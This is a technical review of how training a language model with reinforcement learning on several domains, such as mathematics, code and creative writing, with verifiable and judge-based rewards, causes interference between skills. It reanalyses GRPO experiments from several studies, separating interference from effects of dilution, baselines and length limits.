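# Interference Between Creative and Verifiable Rewards in Multi-Domain Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

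## What happens when one model is trained on several kinds of reward?

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages of training a large language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on worked examples. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

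When reinforcement learning covers several kinds of task, the scores come from different sources. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the known result, but it can't check a short story that way, so developers usually ask a second model to judge it. Training one model on both kinds of task can improve its performance on one while reducing it on another, which researchers call interference. They disagree about how large this effect is. It is also unclear whether creative tasks cause it because readers disagree about what good writing is, or because the scores for writing have different numerical properties.

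### From a score to a changed model

Each training step uses a new batch of prompts, such as competition algebra problems. The model writes several answers to each prompt. The answers differ because the program picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A reward function gives each answer a numerical score. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens of better answers more probable and those of worse answers less probable. A run repeats this for hundreds of steps.

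A domain is a set of prompts of one kind, such as mathematics or creative writing, together with the way their answers receive scores. For $D$ domains, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write the aim of training as a weighted sum:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta),\qquad J(\theta)=\alpha_1J_1(\theta)+\dots+\alpha_DJ_D(\theta),\qquad \alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_D=1$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $J_d(\theta)$ for its average reward in domain $d$. The average is over prompts $p$ drawn from the domain's set $\mathcal{D}_d$ and answers $y$ sampled from the model $\pi_\theta$, with each answer scored by the domain's reward function $R_d(p,y)$. The weight $\alpha_d$ is the share of prompts that come from the domain. Yu and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts, of which 5,000 were mathematics, so sampling uniformly from that pool gives mathematics a weight of 0.25.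 Each domain has its own reward function, but all of them share $\theta$, so an update that makes the model better at code also changes the parameters it uses to write stories.

Most experiments on interference use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do on each prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares the answers to one prompt with each other. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

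$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is $(2\times 0.75^2+6\times 0.25^2)/8=0.1875$, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, credits this normalisation with keeping the signal usable when rewards are sparse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that dividing by the standard deviation also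 favours prompts whose answers vary little in correctness.

The advantage then sets the direction and strength of the update. In the simplified form that *DeepSeekMath* gives, and leaving out its penalty for drifting away from a reference model, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid p,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

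where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$ and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length. Every token of an answer carries the same advantage, so the update reinforces a muddled step in a correct solution along with the good ones. Nothing in the formula refers to mathematics. Eight stories with eight scores from a judging model go through the same arithmetic.

If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, so GRPO needs answers that vary. The usual measure of variety is entropy, the average uncertainty of the model's next-token choices. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, define it for a domain $d$ as

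$$\mathcal{E}(\theta,d)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{D}_d,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\pi_\theta(v\mid p,y_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid p,y_{<t})\right]$$

with $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary. A choice split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 in natural logarithms, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. High entropy does not guarantee a useful group, since eight differently worded solutions can all be wrong.

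### Kinds of reward

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check. The simplest check is answer matching. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematics answer a reward of 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is a set of unit tests, which are small cases with known outputs. For example, a sorting function must return 1, 2, 3 when it receives 3, 1, 2. The reward can be all or nothing, or the share of tests that the code passes.

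Some prompts contain explicit instructions that a program can verify. For example, a prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points, fewer than 80 words and the word "harbour". Cai and colleagues reward the share of constraints met, so an answer that meets two of these three gets 0.67. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares ways to combine five domains, gives 1 only to answers that meet every constraint, so the same answer gets 0. The two rules therefore give the training program rather different information about the same sort of task.

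A judged reward comes from a model's assessment. A scalar reward model is a network, trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Cai and colleagues score their chat domain with an open model of this kind from the Skywork-Reward series. A pairwise judge compares two answers instead. For creative writing, Li and colleagues have a language model reason about two candidates and return one of three verdicts: preferred, tie or dispreferred.

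A rubric is a list of criteria. For a story, the criteria might be that the ending follows from earlier events, the narrator's voice stays consistent and the requested setting appears. A judge can mark each criterion separately and add up the marks, or use the list to guide one overall verdict. *Omni-Thinker* takes the second approach, using a rubric to guide preferences between responses.

### Domain, reward and subjectivity

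Tasks differ in their domain, in the source of their score, and in their subjectivity, which is the degree to which competent human readers disagree about which of two answers is better. These properties can vary separately, so dividing tasks into precise ones with verifiable rewards and creative ones with judged rewards leaves out other possible combinations.

In instruction following, prompts from the same source can carry either a verifiable or a judged reward. *To Mix or To Merge* takes prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, adds checkable instructions and scores the answers by rule. Cai and colleagues also use WildChat prompts, but they score the answers with a reward model. A single request can also have both checkable and subjective parts. If a user asks for a poem of exactly twelve lines, a rule can check the line count, but readers may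 disagree about the poem's quality. A reward based only on the line count would give full marks to a bad poem of the right length.

The type of reward does not always match the type of task. The WildChat prompts used by Cai and colleagues include requests for code, which unit tests could often check, but the reward model scores those too. Yu and colleagues count safety among their five verifiable domains, although it draws on BeaverTails, a dataset of human preferences between two responses to an unsafe prompt. The check against the recorded label is exact, even if the people who gave those preferences disagreed.

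A finding that training on creative writing harms mathematics is hard to interpret, because writing prompts usually differ from mathematics prompts in topic, in the source of the score and in how much readers disagree. The scores can also differ in noise, bias, spread, number of levels and how easily the model can exploit them. The labels "verifiable" and "judged" do not reliably indicate these properties. For example, a sparse set of unit tests is a verifiable reward that wrong code can satisfy. To separate the possible causes, an experimenter would have to vary one while holding the others fixed, and would need some measure of how often readers disagree.

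### Joint, sequential and merged training

Joint training combines prompts from several domains in one run, usually in the same batch, and each domain's reward function scores the answers to that domain's prompts. The proportions vary between studies. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) put equal amounts of mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing into every batch. Cai and colleagues mix mathematics and chat 1:1 in their main setting, and also try 9:1 and 1:9. Li and colleagues sample at random from the pooled datasets, so larger datasets contribute more prompts.

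Sequential training covers one domain at a time, starting each stage from the model produced by the previous one. The order matters, and Li and colleagues choose theirs (code, mathematics, question answering, writing) by measuring how much training on each domain harms performance on the others. Ding and colleagues adopt the same order. Sequential training keeps domains from competing within a batch, but later stages have no reward to preserve what the model learned earlier.

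A third arrangement is to train a separate copy of the model on each domain and then combine these single-domain experts. The simplest way to merge them is to average their parameters. TIES-merging, a common refinement, works on the change that each expert made to the starting model. It discards the small changes, chooses a sign for each parameter and averages only the changes with that sign. Distillation is a slower way to combine the experts. In the on-policy version that *To Mix or To Merge* tests, a new model writes answers to prompts from every domain, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the expert for each prompt's domain.

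Interference is one reason to train models separately and then combine them. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a model for a company's internal requests, reports that joint GRPO consistently lowered instruction following, as the model improved on the other rewards but became laxer about strict constraints. The developers therefore ran GRPO three times from one shared starting point, for instruction following, function calling and general requests, and merged the resulting models by interpolating their weights. These findings come from preliminary experiments, so they are better evidence of why practitioners avoid joint training than of how large the effect is. Separate training also takes more compute. In *To Mix or To Merge*, joint training on five verifiable domains took 58.3% of the GPU hours needed to train five experts and distill them into one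 model, and the two final models scored about the same.

### The choice of baseline

Interference means a lower score in one domain because of training on another, so whether a result counts as interference depends on the baseline. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 29.6% on two coding benchmarks. It reached 32.1% after joint training on four domains, while the expert trained on code alone reached 36.1%. Joint training therefore added 2.5 points to the starting model's score but fell 4.0 points short of the expert's. The gain is relevant to someone who wants to know whether joint training is safe for an existing skill, and the shortfall to someone choosing between one general model and a set of specialists.

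A jointly trained model scoring below a single-domain expert does not prove interference, because the expert may have had more training in that domain. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a variant of GRPO, once on five domains together and once on each domain alone. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the starting model scored 42.49, the joint model 52.66, and the five experts, each tested on its own benchmarks, 55.53. Every run made 500 updates of 128 prompts, but each expert's prompts all came from one domain, while the joint model's were divided among five. If the joint run sampled in proportion to dataset size, mathematics received about 16,000 prompt slots, compared with 64,000 for the mathematics expert, and tool use received about 9,600. Some or all of the 2.87-point gap could therefore be dilution, meaning that each domain got less training, rather than interference between domains.

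The gap also varies widely between domains. Tool use scored 5.38 points below its expert and safety only 0.16 below, although both had 3,000 prompts in the pool. Dilution alone could produce this pattern if safety needs little training before it stops improving, but so could interference that does not affect safety, and the averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A better comparison would use an expert trained on as many prompts and scored answers from its domain as the joint model. Yu and colleagues matched the number of updates, which is not enough because only a fraction of each joint batch comes from any one domain. *To Mix or To Merge* comes close to this by comparing a joint run of 1,000 steps with five separate runs of 200. The joint model averaged 61.18 and the separate runs 57.03, but the second figure was measured after the five models were merged, so it includes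 any performance lost in merging. Cai and colleagues match the amount of training in each domain by having both the experts and the mixed runs go through that domain's prompts twice. The mixed run spreads the mathematics prompts over about twice as many updates, with roughly half as many in each, but this is a much smaller difference than a four-fold gap in the amount of domain training.

Ding and colleagues train each stage until it converges, rather than for a fixed budget, and keep the checkpoint that does best on the current domain. For sequential training, they can therefore use the model's own earlier state as the baseline. The model's mathematics score fell from 66.49 at the end of the mathematics stage to 57.66 after the question-answering and creative-writing stages. Dilution cannot explain that drop, since the model had already reached the higher score. About three quarters of the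 loss, 6.59 points of 8.83, came during question answering, before the model had trained on any creative writing.

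## Does training on creative writing lower mathematics and code scores?

Training on creative writing can lower mathematics and code scores, but the measured losses are small, and the evidence that writing causes them is weak. Li et al., Ding et al. and Cai et al. each trained one model on mathematics together with writing or general chat. All three joint models scored about two points lower in mathematics than a model trained on mathematics alone, and the two studies that tested code found a gap of about four points. However, the joint runs also differed from their baselines in other ways, such as how much mathematics they contained. When researchers trained a model on writing alone, its mathematics score fell in one study and stayed level in another.

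### Models, data and judges

Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions. Their data consisted of 12,000 mathematics word problems, up to 12,000 coding tasks, 5,500 factual questions and 6,650 creative-writing conversations. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini judged the writing by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt and gave it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. To test writing, they measured the model's win rate against GPT-4 on the writing and role-play questions of MT-Bench, a small benchmark of two-turn conversations.

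Ding and colleagues used 5,120 examples from each of the same four domains. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, is smaller and writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. The writing reward had the same three levels, but a much larger Qwen model acted as judge. They tested mathematics on five sets of competition problems, code on the 175 problems in LiveCodeBench-v6, and writing on WritingBench, where the same judge scores each text on several criteria.

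Cai and colleagues mixed 8,523 mathematics problems with 7,544 WildChat prompts, only some of which are requests for stories, so their study is weaker evidence about creative writing in particular. The study used three separate chat tests. WildBench compares answers with a GPT-4 reference on a scale from −100 to 100. AlpacaEval 2 gives a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 answers. Creative Writing v3 covers only fiction, and Claude Sonnet 4 gives each of its 96 story chapters a score out of 100.

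The table shows how many points each run's scores are above or below a baseline. The last column uses a different test in each study, so its values are comparable only within a study.

| Baseline | Run | Mathematics | Code | Writing or chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Li and colleagues, writing only | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| Starting model | Ding and colleagues, writing only | −3.4 | −1.4 | +3.8 |
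| Starting model | Li and colleagues, joint | −0.7 | +2.5 | +8.8 |
| Starting model | Ding and colleagues, joint | +21.6 | +19.0 | +4.5 |
| Single-domain experts | Li and colleagues, joint | −2.1 | −4.0 | +4.7 |
| Single-domain experts | Ding and colleagues, joint | −2.0 | −4.1 | +0.7 |
| Single-domain experts | Cai and colleagues, joint (Qwen) | −2.4 | – | −9.9 |
| Model before the writing stage | Ding and colleagues, writing after code, mathematics and question answering | −2.2 | −0.5 | +4.7 |
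| Model before the writing stage | Ding and colleagues, writing after mathematics | +0.3 | −1.8 | +4.4 |
| Model before the chat stage | Cai and colleagues, chat after two passes of mathematics (Qwen) | −1.3 | – | +35.0 |
| Model before the chat stage | Cai and colleagues, chat after four passes of mathematics (Qwen) | +0.6 | – | +31.2 |

### Training on writing alone

The simplest test is to train a model only on writing and then measure its mathematics and code scores. In Li and colleagues' experiment, both scores barely changed, with mathematics going from 55.5 to 56.0 and code from 29.6 to 30.1. Another table in the same paper lists the writing-only model's mathematics score as 55.6, so the two reported values differ by almost as much as the apparent gain. The training did improve writing, raising the win rate from 74.2 to 78.3.

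After training only on writing, Ding and colleagues' model fell from 43.19 to 39.78 in mathematics, with drops of 1.4 to 5.6 points on all five test sets. Its code score fell from 29.57 to 28.15, a difference of two or three problems out of 175. Because the mathematics score fell on all five sets, the drop is less likely to be due to the particular test questions. It could still be due to chance in the training run, since all five sets test the same trained model and Ding and colleagues did each run only once. They advise caution about small differences.

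The reward does not obviously explain why the studies disagree, because both used a judge that compared an answer with a reference and returned one of three values. The amount of training was also similar. Ding and colleagues' writing-only model came from step 120 of its run, after about 246,000 scored answers, and Li and colleagues' run covered at most 319,000. The studies used different judges, writing prompts and starting models, and Ding and colleagues' starting model has a strangely low mathematics score.

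That model scored 48.75 on AIME24 and 42.50 on AIME25, which each contain 30 problems, from the 2024 and 2025 editions respectively of a hard American school competition. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports 84.7 and 79.2 for the same model. Even after training on mathematics, Ding and colleagues' expert reached 71.77 and 67.71, well below the other paper's scores for the model without that training.

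A limit on answer length is a plausible cause. Ding and colleagues capped answers at 16,384 tokens during training. If the same cap applied in testing, the model would often have reached it before stating its final answer, and would have scored zero on problems it could otherwise solve. The other study found that even a limit of about 32,000 tokens somewhat reduced accuracy in models trained from the related Qwen3-4B, and recommended about 48,000.

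Other results from Ding and colleagues fit this explanation. Training on code alone raised mathematics scores by 16.4 points, and training on question answering alone raised them by 12.1. Some of this gain may be transferred reasoning skill, but scores would also rise if the model had learned to finish its answers within the limit. Similarly, the loss after writing-only training could have occurred because more mathematics answers ran over the limit, even if the model's reasoning was no worse. Counting the unfinished answers before and after the writing run would show whether this happened. Without that count, the 3.4-point loss is weak evidence that training on writing damages mathematical ability.

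### Joint training compared with single-domain experts

Li and colleagues' joint model scored 54.8 in mathematics, and the mathematics expert scored 56.9. Almost all of this gap comes from two small tests. On AIME24, the joint model scored 11.3 and the expert 14.7, a difference of about one problem. On AMC23, which has about 40 problems from an easier competition, the joint model scored 51.0 and the expert 60.0. The average difference on the other four mathematics tests was about 0.1 points, and the joint model scored higher on two of them.

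Mathematics was also an insensitive measure of interference for this model. The expert gained only 1.4 points over the starting model, so other domains had little improvement to interfere with.

The result for code is more convincing. Li and colleagues' joint model scored lower than the code expert on both tests, by 3.2 points on BigCodeBench and 4.8 on LiveCodeBench. Dilution is unlikely to explain the gap, because the joint and expert runs could each make up to three passes through their datasets, which gave the joint model access to as much code practice as the expert. But the gap can't be attributed to writing specifically, because writing supplied only about a fifth of the joint run's prompts and the other domains could have interfered as well. The study has no joint run without writing, so it can't show whether leaving writing out would have helped. Training on mathematics, question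 answering or writing alone did not lower the code score below its starting value, so the joint model improved less than the expert rather than losing an existing coding skill.

Ding and colleagues found gaps of nearly the same size. Their joint model scored 64.80 against 66.84 in mathematics and 48.61 against 52.67 in code, and it was behind on every mathematics set. They also used one of those sets, AIME25, to choose which checkpoint to keep, but leaving it out does not change the mathematics gap.

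Dilution could explain much more here. Each joint batch held 256 prompts, divided equally among four domains, so mathematics received 64 per step. The selected joint checkpoint came from step 1,035, by which point the model had trained on about 66,000 mathematics prompts, counting repeats. The mathematics expert's checkpoint came from step 525, after about 134,000. The same calculation for all three domains gives:

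| Domain | Prompts seen by the joint model | Prompts seen by the expert | Joint score minus expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66,240 | 134,400 | −2.0 |
| Code | 66,240 | 153,600 | −4.1 |
| Writing | 66,240 | 30,720 | +0.7 |

The joint model did worse than the expert in the two domains where it had less practice, and slightly better in the one where it had more. Dilution could explain this pattern without any interference between domains. The pattern doesn't prove dilution, though, because Ding and colleagues trained every run until its performance levelled off, and further mathematics practice might not have helped the joint model. Their method of choosing checkpoints also favoured the experts. They kept each expert at its best point in its own domain, but kept the joint model at its best average over all four, which may not be its best point for mathematics or code.

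Cai and colleagues made the cleanest comparison here because they added only one domain to mathematics and matched the amount of mathematics training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average mathematics score was 61.3 for the expert and 58.9 for the joint model. The joint model scored lower on all three tests, by 1.2 points on MATH500, 2.0 on GSM8K (school word problems) and 4.2 on AIME24. The AIME24 loss is more than half of the total, but it equals little more than one problem out of 30.

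Too little mathematics training does not seem to be the cause. When Cai and colleagues doubled the expert's training to four passes, its score fell slightly, to 60.3. That one-point drop also gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary without a second domain, although it comes from a single pair of results.

The runs also differ in the coefficient that sets the strength of GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model. Cai and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.001 for joint training but 0.0001 or zero for mathematics training. The stronger penalty left the joint model less free to move from its starting point, which could have limited its mathematics score even if the chat prompts did no harm. Li and colleagues and Ding and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in all their runs, so their comparisons do not have this problem.

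Cai and colleagues also varied the proportions of mathematics and chat prompts when training Qwen. Mathematics scores improved steadily as the share of mathematics rose from 10% to 50% to 90%. Either dilution or interference would produce this pattern. At 90% mathematics and 10% chat, the model still scored below the mathematics expert. Dilution does not easily explain this gap, because almost all of the training was mathematics. The stronger penalty could still explain it if the 90% run used the same settings as the other joint runs. Chat scores showed no simple relation to the share of chat prompts.

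The Llama-3.1-8B results add little evidence. The jointly trained model scored 34.1 in mathematics, but Cai and colleagues' main comparison includes no Llama model trained only on mathematics. A Llama model from earlier work, trained only on chat, scored 5.0. Without the starting model's score, that result does not show whether chat training reduced the model's mathematical ability or failed to develop it.

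### Writing as a later stage

The last stage of Ding and colleagues' four-stage run trained on writing and lowered the mathematics score from 59.90 to 57.66. Mathematics scores fell on all five test sets. The code score fell by half a point, question answering did not change, and writing rose from 81.79 to 86.52.

Ding and colleagues got a different result in a second run, which went straight from mathematics to writing, without code or question answering. The mathematics score was 66.84 for the mathematics expert and 67.16 after the writing stage, while writing improved by 4.4 points. Code fell from 34.65 to 32.82, or about three problems. The writing stage was short in both runs, with the selected checkpoints at step 135 in the four-stage run and step 120 in this one.

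Similar amounts of the same kind of writing training were followed by a loss of 2.2 points in one run and a gain of 0.3 in the other. Perhaps the question-answering stage, which had lowered the mathematics score more, had also made that skill easier to disturb. Both changes may also fail to reappear in repeated runs. Still, the second run shows that writing training need not reduce a mathematical skill the model has just acquired.

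Chat had a similarly small effect in Cai and colleagues' sequential runs on Qwen. After two passes of mathematics, a chat stage lowered the mathematics score from 61.3 to 60.0. After four passes, the score rose from 60.3 to 60.9 over the chat stage. The penalty described above probably helped to preserve the mathematics score. Cai and colleagues reset the reference model at the start of each stage, so during the chat stage the penalty pulled the model back towards the version that had just finished training on mathematics.

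In preliminary trials by Cai and colleagues, whether mathematics scores fell during chat training depended on a detail of the mathematics reward. When the reward required only a correct answer, the model did well in the mathematics stage, but its score dropped sharply during chat training. They then gave credit for a correct answer only if the model had also marked off its reasoning and its final response in the required order. This lowered the score at the end of the mathematics stage, but mathematics then kept improving through the chat stage. Both trials used the same type of chat task, so the subjectivity of chat alone cannot explain the difference.

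Some of the original drop may have come from answers in an unexpected layout. The early trials also used an entropy bonus, so the format rule was not the only change.

Li and colleagues' best sequence also ended with training on writing. The final model scored 60.4 in mathematics, above the mathematics expert's 56.9, and 35.4 in code, just below the code expert's 36.1. The paper does not report mathematics scores from before and after the writing stage, so that stage could have caused a small loss. A large loss is unlikely because the final model had the highest mathematics average in the study.

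A similar trade-off appears in the training of a production model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training after pretraining for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised the 235-billion-parameter model's AIME24 score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. The third was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to also answer without a long chain of reasoning. The fourth applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task, using fixed rules, judges that had a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences.

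Scores on AIME24 and LiveCodeBench fell over the last two stages, although the team had tried to prevent this. It had the model from the second stage write new solutions to the original reasoning problems and included them in the training data for the third stage.

This suggests that the problem is not limited to small academic experiments, but it is weak evidence about creative writing. The third stage included creative writing and role-play, but as worked examples rather than through a reward. The reinforcement learning in the fourth stage covered instruction following, formatting and tool use as well as open-ended requests. No comparison run left out the open-ended tasks, so the decline could have come from any of these, or from the change in how the model reasons.

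### Losses in writing and chat

Interference can also run the other way, with mathematics or code lowering the open-ended scores. In Cai and colleagues' joint run on Qwen, this appears to be the larger effect. The average over the three chat tests was 47.9 for the chat expert and 38.0 for the joint model, a gap about four times as large as the one in mathematics. The separate tests change the picture:

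| Test | Chat expert | Joint model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 44.7 | 47.1 | +2.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 57.2 | 26.2 | −31.0 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 41.7 | 40.7 | −1.0 |

The whole loss is in AlpacaEval. Fiction scores were nearly unchanged, and WildBench scores improved. WildBench also tests general user requests, so a broad decline in conversational ability should have lowered its scores too. The AlpacaEval drop may therefore have a narrower cause, such as a change in style that its judge rated lower.

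The drop in chat scores was also inconsistent. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain, the joint model's chat average on Qwen was 49.3, slightly above the chat expert's. On Llama, the joint model averaged 5.8 points below the chat-only model from earlier work, but the pattern across benchmarks reversed. AlpacaEval rose by 5.9 points, while WildBench fell by 20.6 and creative writing by 2.5.

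Training on mathematics after chat lowered the creative writing scores of Cai and colleagues' Qwen model. After four passes of chat training, the model scored 47.6 on the fiction test. Two passes of mathematics lowered this to 40.4, and four passes to 36.4. These losses of 7.2 and 11.2 points are larger than any mathematics loss that followed writing or chat training in the table above, although the scales differ. When mathematics followed only two passes of chat training, the fiction score fell by just 1.6 points, from 41.7 to 40.1.

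The strength of the penalty may partly explain this asymmetry. The penalty was at least ten times weaker in the mathematics stage than in the chat stage, so mathematics training did less to preserve the model's earlier writing behaviour than chat training did to preserve its earlier mathematics. A fair comparison of the two directions would use the same penalty coefficient in both stages.

The other two studies found that training on mathematics or code had smaller effects on writing. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics alone lowered the writing score from 82.44 to 81.38, and training on code alone left it almost unchanged. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics had no effect on the writing score, and training on code lowered it by 2.6 points. Training on question answering lowered the writing score much more, from 74.2 to 63.0, but lowered the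 mathematics score by only 0.4 points.

Joint training had the opposite effect on writing in both studies. Li and colleagues' joint model reached a win rate of 83.0, above the writing expert's 78.3. This is encouraging, but the test used only 20 MT-Bench questions, ten from each of two categories, so a single question can be worth 5 points, more than the 4.7-point gap between the models. The drop after question-answering training likewise amounts to little more than two questions.

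Ding and colleagues' writing scores have a different weakness. The model that gave rewards during training also marked the final test, and it had written the reference answers for half of the 5,120 training examples. For those examples, the trained model was rewarded for writing answers that the judge preferred to its own. A four-point gain on WritingBench could therefore mean that the model wrote better or that it had learned this judge's preferences. The measured losses in mathematics and code still count, because those scores do not depend on the judge.

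Cai and colleagues marked fiction with a different model from the one that gave rewards, so their creative-writing scores are less open to this objection. On that test, the mathematics expert scored 32.7, the joint model 40.7 and the chat expert 41.7. The joint model thus had nearly all of the chat expert's lead over the mathematics expert in fiction, but it scored 2.4 points lower in mathematics than the mathematics expert.

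## Do domains with checkable answers also interfere with each other?

Domains with checkable answers do interfere with each other, in some experiments more than writing interferes with mathematics. They serve as a control for subjectivity, because when fixed checks score both domains, subjectivity cannot be why one harms the other. If the harm is as large as the two to four points that separated joint models from experts in the writing studies, then interference of that size can arise without subjectivity.

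The amount of interference varies a lot between studies. In one, five checkable domains barely interfered with each other, while in another, further training on mathematics cut a model's science score by a third.

### Five domains with little interference

*To Mix or To Merge* provides the best evidence that checkable domains can coexist. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on about 14 million worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use.

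The joint model beat the relevant single-domain expert on six of nine benchmarks. In mathematics it scored 81.2 against 77.7 on AIME24, and 73.4 against 70.4 on AIME25. If the joint run sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, it reached these scores with about 32,000 mathematics prompts, compared with 51,200 for the expert. Code was the main exception, with the joint model 1.8 and 2.3 points behind on two versions of LiveCodeBench. By the same estimate, it used only about 28,000 coding prompts against the expert's 51,200, which could explain this gap. The 2.3-point gap is also a difference of only four problems, each attempted once.

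Training on one domain often helped another. The fine-tuned model scored 56.0 on the AIME24 mathematics test before reinforcement learning, 61.6 after training on code alone, and 64.7 after training on science alone. The mathematics expert beat the science expert on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 58.5 to 53.8. Tool use gained at most 0.6 points from training on any other single domain, but the joint model beat the tool-use expert by 1.6 points.

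An average can hide losses on particular problems, so the researchers also compared the joint model with the mathematics expert on each of the 30 problems in AIME25, using 64 attempts per problem. They report gains on 16 problems, losses on 11 and ties on three, but the table in the same appendix shows 12 gains, nine losses and nine ties. Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because the table is precise enough to show a difference of one attempt in 64.

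Gains outnumber losses on either count, but the joint model's overall advantage depends on three problems where its success rate was 41 to 50 percentage points higher than the expert's. On the other 27, it averaged about 1.6 points below the expert. On two of those 27, it was more than 20 points lower, a larger gap than chance variation between attempts would usually produce. So there seems to be some interference, but the average doesn't show it because of larger gains on other problems.

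Joint training also lowered the model's score for judging its own reasoning, which the nine benchmarks do not measure. The researchers asked each model whether its written reasoning was sufficient to support a correct answer, and checked these judgements against the known answers. The fine-tuned model scored 83.3 on average and the five experts between 77.0 and 91.1, but the joint model scored 58.1. The researchers take this as a sign of interference between the domains. Part of the drop could be a formatting problem, because they counted any reply without a readable verdict as "insufficient".

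### Puzzles, mathematics and code

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan et al., 2025) found larger conflicts when training Qwen2.5-7B models on mathematics, code and two kinds of logic puzzle. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, every character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who is who. In the other kind, which ZebraLogicBench tests, the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. HumanEval and MBPP test the writing of short Python programs.

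The table gives results for the base model, which had no fine-tuning on instructions.

| Training data | Knights and knaves | ZebraLogicBench | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0.3 | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| Puzzles | 89.3 | 34.7 | 78.7 | 64.0 |
| Puzzles and code | 75.0 | 35.3 | 84.2 | 65.6 |
| Puzzles and mathematics | 68.6 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 64.8 |
| All three | 68.1 | 31.3 | 78.7 | 68.6 |

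Adding code lowered the average puzzle score from 62.0 to 55.2. The whole loss was in knights-and-knaves puzzles, and scores on grid puzzles improved slightly. Adding mathematics lowered the average more, to 49.8. Less practice on puzzles may be part of the reason, since the settings allowed 25 passes through the data for puzzles alone but 12 for any mixture with mathematics. The comparison with code does not match the amount of puzzle practice either.

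After training on puzzles and mathematics, the model scored 25.0 on HumanEval, the most striking result in the table. The score rose slightly early in the run and then fell steeply, which Li, Pan and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting. But the MBPP score ended where it started, at 64.8, and a model that had lost the ability to program should have done badly on both tests. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none, so the examples may have helped the model format its code.

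Training on mathematics alone produced similarly odd results. One dataset of mathematics problems raised the HumanEval score to 82.0 and lowered the MBPP score to 39.2. Both benchmarks test programming, so a change in the form of the answers seems a more likely cause of these large, opposite shifts than a change in programming ability.

Prior instruction tuning also affected the outcome. Training on code lowered the base model's score on MATH500 from 56.4 to 50.8, but raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 69.0 to 72.0. Li, Pan and colleagues found inconsistent formatting in the base model's answers that stopped the scoring program from extracting the final answer. They suggest that the rigid structure of the coding data had made the model's output less flexible.

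### The effect of training order

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used the same base model as *To Mix or To Merge*, but went straight to GRPO without fine-tuning it first. They trained on 5,000 problems from each of four domains: mathematics, multiple-choice science, knights-and-knaves logic and a varied set of puzzles. Reversing the order of mathematics and science changed the results for both:

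| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| That domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Further training on mathematics lowered the science expert's score by 12.9 points, far more than any loss in mathematics or code in the writing studies. The same run also ended 5.0 points below the mathematics expert in mathematics. Forgetting cannot explain that gap, because mathematics was the last stage of training. Either the earlier science training made the model learn mathematics less well, or the gap is chance variation between runs.

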